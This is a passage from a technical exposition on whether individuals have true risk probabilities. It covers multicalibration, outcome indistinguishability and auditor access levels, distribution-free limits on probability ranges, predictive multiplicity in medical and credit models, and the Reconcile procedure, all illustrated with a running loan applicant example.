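| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised scores | 1/ε^2.5 | 5.7 times as much |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^2.67 | 6.3 times as much |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 times as much |

The figure for multicalibration applies when the list of groups gets longer as the permitted error ε gets smaller. If the number of groups stays fixed, the data needed grows only like 1/ε², as it does for calibration. For example, three groups divide people into at most eight combinations, and the lender can use the observed rate in each combination as its prediction.

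A model with randomised scores draws each person's score at random from a range of possible values. It needs less data to achieve calibrated multiaccuracy, but Lu and colleagues note that randomising does not reduce the data needed for full multicalibration. The lender would have trouble defending such a model to Alice, who could apply twice with the same file and get two different scores.

Multicalibration also has a practical benefit that calibration lacks. With a suitable list of groups, decision makers who weigh errors differently can all use the same model, and each will do about as well as with whichever of a set of simpler rules suits them best. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have this benefit without being right even on average.

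Suppose that half of 1,000 borrowers default, in a pattern so complex that none of the simpler rules does better than guessing. A model that gives every defaulter 1 and every repayer 0.5 would serve the decision makers at least as well as any of those rules. But its average score is 0.75, which implies 750 defaults instead of 500. A lender therefore can't show that its scores are right on average by showing that they lead to better decisions than simpler rules do. It would need to meet a stricter standard, which also requires the scores to predict correctly how much better a decision maker will do with the model than with one of the rules. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any model that meets this standard must satisfy a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

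## Outcome indistinguishability, or predictions that no permitted test can refute

Multicalibration compares scores with observed rates, one group at a time. Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader standard, called outcome indistinguishability, that covers other checks an auditor might want to run. A model meets this standard if nobody with limited computing power can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the model's scores. The standard doesn't require checking whether a score equals a person's true probability, which nobody can observe.

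Model A gives Alice a score of 0.30, so to simulate her outcome, a computer writes "default" next to her name with probability 0.30 and "repaid" otherwise. It does the same for every other applicant, using their own scores. The lender then has two sets of records for the same people, one with real outcomes and one with simulated outcomes. If the scores are the true probabilities, the two sets differ only by chance, so any systematic difference counts against the model.

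The idea comes from cryptography, where a string of bits is random enough if no feasible computation can tell it from truly random bits.

### The definition

A test (computer scientists call it a distinguisher) is a procedure A that looks at one person's file and an outcome, and answers 1 or 0. Write x for the file, y for the real outcome and ỹ for the simulated one. A model p is outcome indistinguishable, for a given list of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test A on the list satisfies

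$$\big|\Pr[A(x,y;p)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y;p)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

In words, the test must be almost equally likely to answer 1 whether it is shown a randomly chosen person's real outcome or the simulated one. Only a difference in how often it answers 1 counts against the model, and the answer itself needn't mean anything. The p after the semicolon stands for whatever access the test has to the model.

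Suppose the model gives all 10,000 applicants a score of 0.12, and a test returns 1 if the person lives in Alice's postcode and defaulted. The test returns 1 for 224 of the real records, a probability of 0.0224. The simulation produces about 96 defaults among the 800 people in the postcode, a probability of 0.0096. The gap is 0.0128, so the model fails if the tolerance ε is 0.01. It passes if ε is 0.05, even though its scores for the postcode are 0.16 below the default rate there. A list of tests therefore protects small groups only if ε is very small.

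The definition also considers one file at a time. An auditor who sees m files together may achieve a gap m times as large. The proof by Dwork and colleagues needs a tolerance of 0.0005 for single files to keep the gap below 0.05 for an auditor with 100 files.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years under some treatment. The board receives old patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and has to tell which. The board can have one of four levels of access to the program.

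1. *No access.* The board sees each patient's file and an outcome, but no scores.
2. *Sample access.* The board also sees the program's score for each patient in the sample.
3. *Query access.* The board can ask the program for a score for anyone, including patients outside the sample. The paper calls this oracle access.
4. *Code access.* The board can read the program itself.

Ordinary calibration is also a form of outcome indistinguishability. Gopalan and Hu show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who sees only scores and outcomes could tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

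### Why the first two levels amount to multiaccuracy and multicalibration

At the first level, choose any group S and let the test answer 1 if the person belongs to S and has the outcome. On real outcomes, the probability of a 1 is the group's share of the population, P(S), times its observed rate. On simulated outcomes, it is P(S) times the group's average score. The gap is therefore

$$P(S)\cdot\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x\in S]-\mathbb{E}[p(x)\mid x\in S]\,\big| .$$

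The second factor is the error that multiaccuracy limits. If a model passes this test for every listed group, with ε set to α times the smallest group's share, it is multiaccurate to within α. Alice's postcode contains 8% of the applicants, so limiting the error there to 0.05 requires an ε of 0.004. The same limit for the 25 people who share her occupation and postcode requires an ε of 0.000125.

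The argument also works in the other direction. An outcome is either 0 or 1, so a first-level test has only two possible inputs for each file. The test therefore defines two groups, which may overlap. One contains the people for whom it outputs 1 when given a default, and the other contains those for whom it outputs 1 when given a repayment. The gap is at most the sum of the model's average errors in these two groups. A model whose average error is at most ε/2 in each group therefore passes, so a first-level test, however elaborate, can only reject a model that is wrong on average in some group.

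At the second level, the test can also select people by their scores. The bigger lender's model was wrong about renters at 0.40 and at 0.70, but the two errors cancelled out, so among its 1,500 borrowers, a test for renters who defaulted finds 550 in the real records and about 550 in the simulated ones. A test for renters who scored 0.40 and defaulted finds 250 in the real records but only about 200 in the simulated ones. The gap is 50/1,500, or 0.033, which is the share of people the test selects (a third) times the model's error for them (0.10).

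Running such a test for every listed group at every score amounts to checking for multicalibration. Conversely, any second-level test defines two groups at each score. A model that is multicalibrated for these groups can be badly wrong only for combinations of group and score that contain very few people. The proof first rounds the scores to a fixed grid, because otherwise each score might belong to only one person.

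### The cost of passing

Dwork and colleagues prove that some model passes at each level, however complicated the real process is. They extend the multicalibration algorithm to correct the scores whenever a permitted test can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. Everyone starts with a score of 0.5, so the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities is at most 0.25. Each correction reduces this distance by at least 3ε²/4, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 if ε is 0.05.

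The size of the final model depends on what each correction adds to it. At the first two levels, each correction adds about two copies of a test, so the final size is on the order of s/ε², where s is the number of elementary logical operations in the largest test. At the third level, a test can query the model up to q times. The corrected model has to reproduce the answers, so it contains up to 2q + 1 copies of the previous model. With ten queries per test, the model can become 21 times larger with each correction and about 4 million times larger after five. At the fourth level, longer code also allows longer tests, and the limit on size grows even faster.

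| Access | Equivalent standard | Model size is at most of the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Sampled scores | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Queries | | s · q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | | s^(2^(c/ε²)) |

In the table, c stands for a constant that may differ between the two rows.

These are upper limits, so a better construction might produce smaller models, but Dwork and colleagues argue that little improvement is possible at the third level. Their example uses cliques, which are groups of people in a network who all know one another. Each file describes a network and gives a clique size, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact computed from the number of cliques of that size. Many computer scientists believe the time needed to count cliques of k people in a network of n people grows like n raised to a power proportional to k.

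Counting large cliques takes more computation than a test is allowed, but a test can check the model's answers against one another. Any clique of five that includes a particular person consists of that person and a clique of four among their acquaintances. The test can query the model about cliques of four among each person's acquaintances and add up the answers. The sum counts each clique of five once per member, so dividing by five gives the number the test needs to check the outcome. Another test uses answers about cliques of three to check the answers about cliques of four, and so on down to a size that a test can count by itself. The tests also allow for occasional wrong answers.

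Each test takes about n³ time, whatever the size of the largest cliques. But a model that passes all of them has to be right about the largest cliques in nearly every network, which takes almost as much work as counting them. So if the belief about cliques is correct, some processes take a great deal of computation to imitate even when all the tests run quickly. Nothing similar can happen at the first two levels.

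### The case for query access

Dwork and colleagues infer that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to query the model. In the clique example, some computationally efficient model passes every second-level test of a given size, because the limit of s/ε² holds for every process, but no efficient model passes all the third-level tests of about the same size. The efficient model would therefore satisfy an auditor who sees only sampled scores but not one who can query the model, even if both have the same computing power.

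A simpler invented example shows what an auditor gains by querying the model. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a score of 0.20, and each file contains the details of a relative who has guaranteed the loan. Of the 500 borrowers whose guarantor would score above 0.30, 150 default. Of the other 500, 50 default. The scores are calibrated, since 200 of the 1,000 default. An auditor who can query the model gets a score for each guarantor and counts the defaults among borrowers whose guarantor scores above 0.30. There are 150 in the real records and about 100 in the simulated ones, a gap of about 0.05 as a share of all 1,000 borrowers. An auditor who sees only the borrowers' scores can't run this test without another way to estimate the guarantors' risk.

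The auditor in this example has to choose each query after seeing a borrower's file. Dwork and colleagues show that queries add little if an auditor must make them all in advance and can keep only a short summary of the answers. If the summary consists of ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible summaries, and 1,024 second-level tests could do the same job. So a company that runs a fixed set of queries for an auditor and reports a few totals has not provided the access that the argument supports.

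The inference seems sound, but it shows only that such failures are possible. The clique example depends on an unproved assumption and on outcomes with an unusually regular structure, so we can't use it to estimate how often real credit or court models fail in this way. It is still a good reason not to treat a table of past scores and outcomes as a complete audit.

### A wrong model that nobody can detect

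A model that passes the tests can still be wrong. In the world where hidden coin tosses settled every applicant's outcome in advance, a model that gives everyone 0.5 passes at all four levels, provided no feasible computation can recover the tosses. Reading the model's code doesn't reveal the error, because the code just outputs 0.5 for everyone. Dwork and colleagues say that their method can learn an incorrect model that "cannot be detected by efficient inspection", and they call it futile to try to recover nature's true model from observations.

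They also describe a test that could detect the error. It takes a real outcome and a number, and is meant to distinguish whether the number is the true probability or the model's score. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the distance between the number and the outcome, and otherwise outputs 1. In the world of hidden coin tosses, the true probabilities match the outcomes exactly, so the test always outputs 1 for them. For the model's 0.5, it outputs 1 only half the time. If all the true probabilities are near 0 or 1, only a model close to them can pass.

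But nobody can run this test without already having the true probabilities. Rothblum's *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* emphasises that no level of access includes them, because they are "unknowable".

### Whether passing makes a score correct

Dwork and colleagues compare a model that passes every permitted test to a scientific hypothesis that observation cannot falsify. Scientists don't usually call a hypothesis true just because nobody has refuted it, so passing the tests may not make a model's scores correct. Someone could still define correct scores that way, and Gopalan and Hu come close to this when they describe a calibrated model as a "plausible explanation" of the outcomes.

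The definition also gives strange results for individuals, because first- and second-level tests assess a model's scores as a whole and barely constrain any one of them. Models C and D, which were both multicalibrated for Alice's occupation and postcode, pass the corresponding second-level tests with a tolerance of 0.004. They give Alice 0.12 and 0.28, so both scores would be correct under the definition. The lender could also change her score to 0 or 1 and leave everyone else's alone. She is one of 10,000 applicants, so the change would alter the gap on any first- or second-level test by at most 0.0002, and the model would still pass unless it was already close to failing.

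Correctness would also depend on the tests and the files. Even if nothing about Alice had changed, her score could become incorrect because an auditor bought a faster computer or the lender started recording job losses, since either could allow new tests. Dwork and colleagues accept this and suggest updating the model whenever richer files let a test refute it. Each significant update brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the number of such updates is limited. They also point out that a file can identify a person uniquely and still lack information relevant to the outcome. For example, almost everyone's DNA is unique, but it doesn't determine whether they can repay a loan.

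On the epistemic view, scores can legitimately depend on the information base. But this creates a fairness problem, as Rothblum warns, because the same kind of file can be informative about most people and uninformative about a minority. A model could pass every test for both groups and still be much worse at telling safe borrowers from risky ones in the minority.

Outcome indistinguishability works better as a replacement for the question of whether scores are true, and recent work makes that replacement more complete. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, study forecasts made one at a time, for cases that an adversary may choose, without assuming that true probabilities exist. Their method chooses each forecast so that the record will do well on the tests whatever happens next. The guaranteed limit on the average gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so four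 times as many forecasts halve it. The guarantee covers some infinite families of tests and many kinds of outcome, such as the next word in a text or rainfall in all fifty American states. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already extended the standard beyond yes-or-no outcomes, but Farina and Perdomo's method is the first to do this efficiently for infinite families of tests when forecasts are made one at a time.

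If a method is guaranteed, before any outcome is known, to pass in the long run, then passing can't show that it found the true probabilities. Older theorems about forecast testing support the same conclusion.

Rothblum explains why passing still justifies using the scores for certain purposes. Suppose a lender wants to know whether decisions based on its scores are at least as good as a simple rule, such as rejecting all renters. In the simulated records, the scores are the true probabilities, so the decisions that look best according to the scores can't do worse on average than the rule. A test can check this on a large batch of files, and the result will almost always be yes when the outcomes are simulated. If the model passes, the result must almost always be yes on real outcomes too. The lender's decisions are then at least about as good as the rule, whether or not the scores are true.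 The argument covers every group and rule for which the list includes such a test, as long as the lender can estimate its losses from a sample.

Passing such tests can provide accurate estimates of losses as well as good decisions. The stricter standard that Casacuberta and colleagues connect with calibrated multiaccuracy is a version of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests compare a decision maker's losses in the real and simulated records. In the earlier example, half of the borrowers default, and the model gives every defaulter 1 and every repayer 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.125, while a rule that gives everyone 0 scores 0.5, so the model is better by 0.375. In the simulated records, three quarters of the borrowers default and the rule scores 0.75, while the model still scores 0.125. A lender that trusted the simulation would expect an improvement of 0.625 instead of the actual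 0.375, so the model fails this kind of test even though it is useful.

In practice, nobody can run every test of a given size. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes the more modest audit of training a distinguisher on held-out data and checking whether it can tell real outcomes from the model's. The audit finds an error if the distinguisher succeeds, but a failure doesn't rule out errors, because a better distinguisher might succeed.

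Even a model that passes every test may be a poor guide to how a lender should treat people. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum point out in *From the Real Towards the Ideal* that success depends on a person's environment as well as on the person, and that environments don't treat all groups equally. For example, if people in Alice's postcode default more often because lenders charge them higher interest, a model has to reproduce that pattern to pass. The three researchers study ways to convert predictions for the real world into predictions for a better one.

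## Whether data can single out one number for one person

A lender that can't find Alice's exact probability of default could report a range, such as 0.25 to 0.35, and collect more data to narrow it. The ranges should close in on her true chance of default if she has one, but it isn't clear what they would close in on if, as von Mises held, she has no probability of her own. Mathematicians have worked out what a lender can guarantee about such ranges, and medical researchers have measured how much good models' scores for the same patient can differ.

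### A limit on guaranteed ranges

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers methods that study past cases, read a new person's file x and return a range C(x) for that person's probability. Write π(x) for the probability of the outcome among people with exactly that file. The range must contain π(x) at least 90% of the time, whatever process generated the data:

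$$\Pr[\pi(x)\in C(x)]\ge 0.9\quad\text{for every possible process.}$$

This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because it holds on average over new applicants, not for Alice in particular, and π(x) depends only on what is in her file. Even so, Barber proves that if exact files never repeat, the ranges generally can't shrink to a point, however many cases the method uses. The idea behind the proof is similar to the earlier example of two worlds that can't be distinguished from data.

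1. In the first world, every file has a probability of default of 0.30.
2. In the second, someone has tossed a coin for each possible file, with a 30% chance of heads. Everyone whose file got heads will default and everyone else will repay, so every probability is 0 or 1.
3. If no file appears twice, the records look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same ranges.
4. The guarantee also covers the second world, where an applicant's probability equals their outcome. The range must therefore contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The ranges are the same in the first world, so they must contain the outcome that often there too.

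A range of 0.25 to 0.35 contains neither 0 nor 1, so a method with this guarantee can return it at most 10% of the time, even if 0.30 is exactly right.

Barber also calculates how short the ranges can be on average. Suppose everyone has the same probability t, and the method may miss it a fraction α of the time. If α is less than t and t is at most 1/2, the average length is at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2t} .$$

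With t = 0.30 and α = 0.10, the minimum is 0.83. The shortest ranges that meet the guarantee run from 0 to 1 two-thirds of the time, and otherwise from 0 to a random upper limit. The number of past cases doesn't appear in the formula, so even a lender with ten billion records can't get below this minimum. The minimum is lower for rare outcomes (0.05 if everyone's probability is 0.01), because a short range starting at 0 then usually contains the outcome.

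The theorem limits what a lender can guarantee but doesn't rule out good estimates. Model A's 0.30 could be exactly right for every file it covers. But the lender couldn't prove this from its records without assuming something about how files and probabilities are related.

### When files repeat

Data can distinguish the two worlds only once two people have the same file. Two such people always have the same outcome in the second world, but often have different outcomes in the first. Among n people there are about n²/2 pairs, so if there are M equally common files, about n²/(2M) pairs will match. The lender's 10,000 applicants would include about 50 matching pairs if there were a million possible files, but probably none or one if there were 100 million.

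Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, prove that this is where the limit changes. If M is much larger than n², guaranteed ranges can't shrink to a point. If M is much smaller, they can, and the shortest possible length is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}} .$$

Ranges can therefore shrink even when the lender has never seen most of the possible files. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion files, over ten times the square of 10,000. But Lee and Barber note that many combinations rarely occur in real data, so the number that matters may be much smaller. If the files include exact incomes and dates of birth, almost none will repeat.

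The lender could create repeats by rounding incomes and deleting dates. Its ranges would then describe people whose rounded files match Alice's, and someone would have to decide how much to round, which is the reference class problem again.

### Assumptions that would lift the limit

The limit disappears if the lender may assume that the second world is impossible. One way is to assume a formula, as logistic regression does. If the formula is right, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

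Another way is to assume that people with similar files have similar probabilities, with a known limit on how fast the probability can change from one file to the next. This is weaker than assuming a formula, but it requires far more data. With d numerical features, the error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(2+d)} .$$

Halving the width of the range takes 16 times as much data with two features and 4,096 times as much with ten. The lender also has to know beforehand a limit on how sharply the probability can change as the features change. Lee and Barber point out that ranges can't narrow at this rate if nobody knows how smooth that relationship is.

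Credit analysts and medical researchers accept the first kind of assumption whenever they fit a logistic regression and report its margins of error. Someone who believes in propensities has some reason to accept the second kind, since similar causes usually have similar tendencies. But two people with similar files can be in very different situations, so the narrow range might still not contain Alice's own chance.

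A follower of de Finetti can accept either assumption more easily, because they would take it to describe the officer's own credences. An officer might be equally confident about two nearly identical borrowers without believing that they have equal chances. The data would then narrow down what the officer should believe, and an officer who began with different assumptions could end up with a different number. Höltgen thinks there are no true probabilities, so in his view the range cannot contain one. He would still need to assume that new borrowers resemble old ones before expecting a model to stay calibrated.

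### How far good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of about equal accuracy give the same person different predictions. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) describes several ways to measure it. Some count how often models agree on a decision, and others measure how much one person's score varies between models. The two kinds can give different results. With the lender's cutoff of 0.20, scores of 0.19 and 0.21 lead to opposite decisions, while scores of 0.30 and 0.90 both lead to rejection.

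Models can disagree because they use different information, because they have too little data, or because someone made an arbitrary choice in building them. These causes often occur together, but they have different implications for whether a person has one correct probability.

### Different information

Doctors documented large disagreements between risk estimates for the same patient long before most hospitals used machine learning. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews the early evidence. In the clearest comparison, from 1995, Lemeshow, Klar and Teres applied two models of the risk of death to 11,320 intensive care patients. The models were about equally good by the usual measures, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But the two estimates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points for 19% of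 patients, and by more than 20 points for another 20%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

Later studies had similar results. Four models that predict death after a heart attack agreed only modestly about individuals when applied to 40,830 patients (agreement statistics ranged from 0.33 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two sets of breast cancer risk estimates for 491 women had a correlation of 0.55. Stern warns that some of these studies compared models that were not equally accurate.

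Stern also gives a small example of how equally good models can differ. Suppose three of six patients have an event, and a model puts two of those three and one of the others in a high-risk group. The event rate is then 2/3 in that group and 1/3 in the low-risk group. There are nine ways to do this, all equally well calibrated and equally good at separating high risk from low, and no patient is in the same group in all nine. Doctors who had all nine models couldn't use the usual measures to choose between them. However, the example sorts patients whose outcomes are already known, so it can't show that doctors could find nine such models in advance.

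Stern argues that the disagreements suggest patients have no unique risk, but that doesn't follow, because someone who believes in true chances would also expect the models to disagree. Each model averages over patients who match on the risk factors it uses, and those patients may have very different chances. On the propensity view, at least one of two differing scores is wrong about the patient's chance, and probably both are. On the frequency view, both scores can be correct rates for different groups, and no further fact makes one of them the patient's own rate.

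The epistemic view also allows both scores, but only for doctors who have different information. A doctor who has all 22 risk factors should want a model that uses them together. The disagreement can help improve the models, which is the idea behind the Reconcile procedure.

In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly, with records of 3.8 million patients in England. They began with the risk factors in QRISK2, a model of heart disease and stroke that English doctors used when deciding whether to prescribe statins. They then added more risk factors, as well as the calendar year and region, and finally changed how they filled in missing measurements. Among patients whose ten-year risk was between 9% and 10% in the first model, the middle 95% of risks in the last model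 ran from 4.4% to 16.3% for women and from 4.6% to 15.8% for men. Doctors could offer statins at a risk of 10%, and the researchers estimated that the choice of model could change the eligibility of 3.8 million people.

The models had almost identical C statistics, all between 0.86 and 0.87. This standard measure is the probability that, of two patients, a model gives the higher risk to the one who has a heart attack or stroke sooner. But it depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

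Calendar year caused the most disagreement between the models. The rate of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% a year, which would roughly halve it over the study's 18 years. A model that ignores the year gives today's patients a partly outdated rate, which makes it a worse guide to their risk on any of the views. So not all of the disagreement is between equally legitimate probabilities. The study couldn't test factors missing from the records, such as diet and exercise, which might have moved patients' risks further.

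### Too little data

Even models that use the same information can differ because they were trained on different samples. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this for ovarian tumours in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. Every model used the same six facts about each patient, including her age and the size of the tumour, to estimate the probability that the tumour was cancerous. They tried 594 ways of building a model, each with 100 random training samples, and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger samples, drawn from artificial patients made to resemble real ones.

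The table shows how much the scores varied. The third column gives the average width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's scores. The last column gives the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about surgery, assuming doctors recommend surgery at a risk of 10% or more.

| What varied | Patients in each sample | Width of range | Models in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
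| Sample only | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

When only the sample varied, larger samples removed most of the disagreement between models. A frequentist would call that disagreement ordinary sampling error in a group's rate. On the propensity view, it is an error about a chance, but removing it gives only the average chance for patients with the same six facts. On the epistemic view, models built from different samples are based on different evidence. Each score may be the one its evidence supports, and the scores should converge as the evidence grows.

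George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, isolate a narrower cause. They keep the same people and the same files, and ask how a model's scores would change if chance had given those people different outcomes. They call the variance of a person's score across such redraws the person's "regret". For a group of n people with identical files and a probability of p, it is approximately

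$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} .$$

If the 1,000 people in model A's risky group had identical files and each had a probability of 0.30, regret would be 0.00021 and chance would typically move their score by about 1.4 percentage points. If the 25 people who share Alice's occupation and postcode each had a probability of 0.20, regret would be 0.0064 and chance would typically move their score by 8 percentage points. The lender's cutoff is also 0.20, so chance in the repayments of the other 24 people could easily decide whether Alice gets a loan.

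Nobody can rerun old loans, so George and colleagues simulate the redraws. They fit a model, use its scores to generate new outcomes for the same people, fit another model to those outcomes, and repeat. They applied this to 13 million American mortgages from 2020 to 2024, using 22 features per mortgage to predict whether the borrower would fall 30 days behind. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical change of less than one percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, or about 15 points. High regret was more common among borrowers who had fallen behind.

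These figures depend on the first model being roughly right, because it generates all the simulated outcomes. A model that gave every borrower 0 or 1 would generate the same outcomes every time, and everyone's estimated regret would be zero. In tests where George and colleagues knew the true probabilities, the method usually gave reasonable estimates, but it underestimated regret for some of the people whose scores were least stable. Regret measures only how much scores vary, so a model with low regret can still give someone a badly wrong score.

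### Arbitrary choices

In the ovarian study, the researchers varied not only the sample but also the type of model, the definitions of some measurements, the treatment of missing values and the hospital that supplied the training data. When all of these varied, larger samples did much less to narrow the spread of a patient's scores. With 10,000 patients in each sample, the middle 95% of one patient's scores still covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

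The thousands of models that disagreed this much varied in quality. They were good on average, but some were poorly calibrated, and some were worse for making decisions than using no model at all. Two thirds of the ways of building a model also used data from Rome or Malmö, while all 100 test patients came from Leuven. On the other hand, the researchers kept the same six facts throughout, so they left out the cause of disagreement that was prominent in intensive care.

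The choice of technique had a large effect on individual patients' predicted risks in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020), which compared 19 techniques on the records of 3.6 million English patients. Some patients had a risk of heart disease or stroke of about 10% under QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. The same patients had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% under a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 2.4% to 7.2% under a neural network. The models' C statistics, which measure how well they rank patients by risk, were all about 0.87.

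Almost all of the neural network's scores were lower than QRISK3's, which suggests a shared error more than random disagreement. A likely reason, according to the study, is that some models treated patients who left the records early as if they had stayed healthy, and these models substantially underestimated risk. A propensity theorist, a frequentist and a Bayesian could all reject such a model as less valid for this reason.

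Changing only the random seed is a purer test, because the seed, a number that determines a computer's random choices, has nothing to do with the patient. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 copies of each design on each kind of image, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. They counted a diagnosis as unstable if even one of the 50 copies disagreed with the rest. Unstable diagnoses made up 1.2% of one design's diagnoses from images of blood cells and 50% of another design's diagnoses from breast ultrasounds.

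The ultrasound result comes from only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, the study's main method would treat error rates of 10% and 21% as indistinguishable, so the copies may not have been equally good. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, found more differences. For one model design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. That probably overstates the differences, because the best result among 50 copies is likely to be partly luck. The study also counted changed diagnoses, not changed probabilities, so it can't show whether a patient's probability moved from 0.49 to 0.51 or from 0.10 to 0.90.

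When two scores for a patient differ only because of the random seed, it is hard to defend both as legitimate probabilities. On the propensity view, at least one score is wrong, because changing the seed doesn't change the patient's chance. On the evidential version of the epistemic view, the seed is not evidence about the patient, so it can't justify a different score. A permissivist could say that the evidence allows both scores, but the patient might still object to having one picked at random. For Höltgen, two seeds produce two methods, and if both are calibrated where it matters, there is no fact about which one gives the patient's real probability.

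A hospital can partly solve this problem by averaging the scores of many copies of the model, since the average hardly depends on any one seed. Banerjee and colleagues studied which predictions a system should send to a human expert. In their tests, which included language models, a fairly small set of models could closely approximate the behaviour of a much larger set. Lockfisch and colleagues tried giving a diagnosis only when every model in a set agreed, and leaving the other cases to doctors. This usually made the diagnoses the models did give more accurate and more stable.

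The average still depends on the model's design, its training set and the facts it uses, so a hospital that chose differently would get a different number. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as the copies in the imaging study did when they consistently misdiagnosed some chest X-rays.

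## Whether two models that share data can go on disagreeing about a person

A lender with two conflicting models can check what happened to the people they disagree about, rather than just average the scores. Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile. They call individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable" but argue that anyone can still challenge a model of them. If one model gives a large group higher scores than the other does, the two imply different numbers of defaults in that group, and the records will show that at least one is wrong. Roth and colleagues conclude that two parties who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing about many people, whatever either thinks a probability is.

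Economists had already found that comparing two forecasters is easier than testing one. When forecasters are tested alone, someone who knows nothing can pass any test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass. But in 2008 two teams described tests that can tell the informed forecaster from the uninformed one when both predict the same events.

### How Reconcile works

Before running the procedure, the user chooses ε, the largest gap between two scores that still counts as agreement, and α, the share of people about whom the models may go on disagreeing.

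1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the population.
2. Divide them into those who get the higher score from the first model and those who get it from the second.
3. In each group, compare the observed rate of the outcome with each model's average score.
4. These four comparisons give four errors. Square each one, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and pick the largest result. Shift that model's scores in that group by the size of the error.
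5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

Step 4 always finds an error of at least ε/2 in at least one model. The larger of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population, and the models' average scores there differ by more than ε, so the observed rate can't be within ε/2 of both averages. Without the division in step 2, gaps in opposite directions could cancel out and hide the error.

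The multicalibration algorithm uses the same correction, which lowers the model's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the squared error. Multicalibration needs a list of groups beforehand, but here the groups are defined by where the models disagree.

### Alice's score after one round

Reconcile needs records that neither model was built on. Suppose the lender tests models A and B on 10,000 new applicants, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.05. Model A gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.30, and model B gives the same people 0.10. Alice's file puts her in this group. The models agree about everyone else.

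Of the 1,000, 140 default. Model A's score is too high by 0.16 and model B's is too low by 0.04, so Reconcile corrects model A and lowers its score for the whole group to 0.14. Its Brier score falls by

$$0.1\times 0.16^2=0.00256 .$$

The models now differ by only 0.04 about these people, so the procedure stops. Alice's score under model A was above the lender's cutoff of 0.20, but her scores under both models are now below it, so she gets the loan. Model B's score stays at 0.10, although the rate in the group is 14%, because the two scores are close enough to count as agreement.

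### The guarantee

The full procedure rounds each correction to a fine grid, which halves the guaranteed improvement. Each round still lowers one model's Brier score by at least αε²/16. Brier scores can't fall below 0, so if the models start with scores of B₁ and B₂, the number of rounds T is limited:

$$T\le\frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2} .$$

When the procedure stops, the models differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of the people, and neither model has a higher Brier score than it started with. With Alice's settings, the procedure takes at most 6,400 rounds for two models that each start with a Brier score of 0.10.

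This guarantee covers the records the lender used. The amount of data needed to extend it to new applicants grows like 1/(α³ε²), so halving α requires eight times as much. The amount doesn't depend on how complicated the models or how detailed the files are. Roth and colleagues say it would be the same even if each file recorded the position of every molecule in a person's body.

They call the requirement remarkably small, which describes how it grows more than its actual size. By their explicit formula, a lender with Alice's settings would need over 200 million records to be 95% sure that the models differ on fewer than 10% of new applicants. Roth and Tolbert give a much lower figure, about 34,000 records when α and ε are both 0.05, but they leave out constant factors. Neither figure is a good guide to how many records a lender would need in practice.

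Researchers keep finding equally accurate models that conflict, even though these disagreements are easy to remove. Roth and colleagues explain that people usually search for the best model within a fixed family, such as logistic regressions. A corrected model generally falls outside the family. To score a new applicant, the lender has to run both original models and then apply every correction in order, which is harder to explain to Alice than a single formula.

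### Tests on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five public data sets on subjects including income, credit, crime and reoffending. They built pairs of models whose Brier scores differed by at most 0.05 but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. Some pairs used different techniques on the same data, and others used the same technique on different people or different facts about them.

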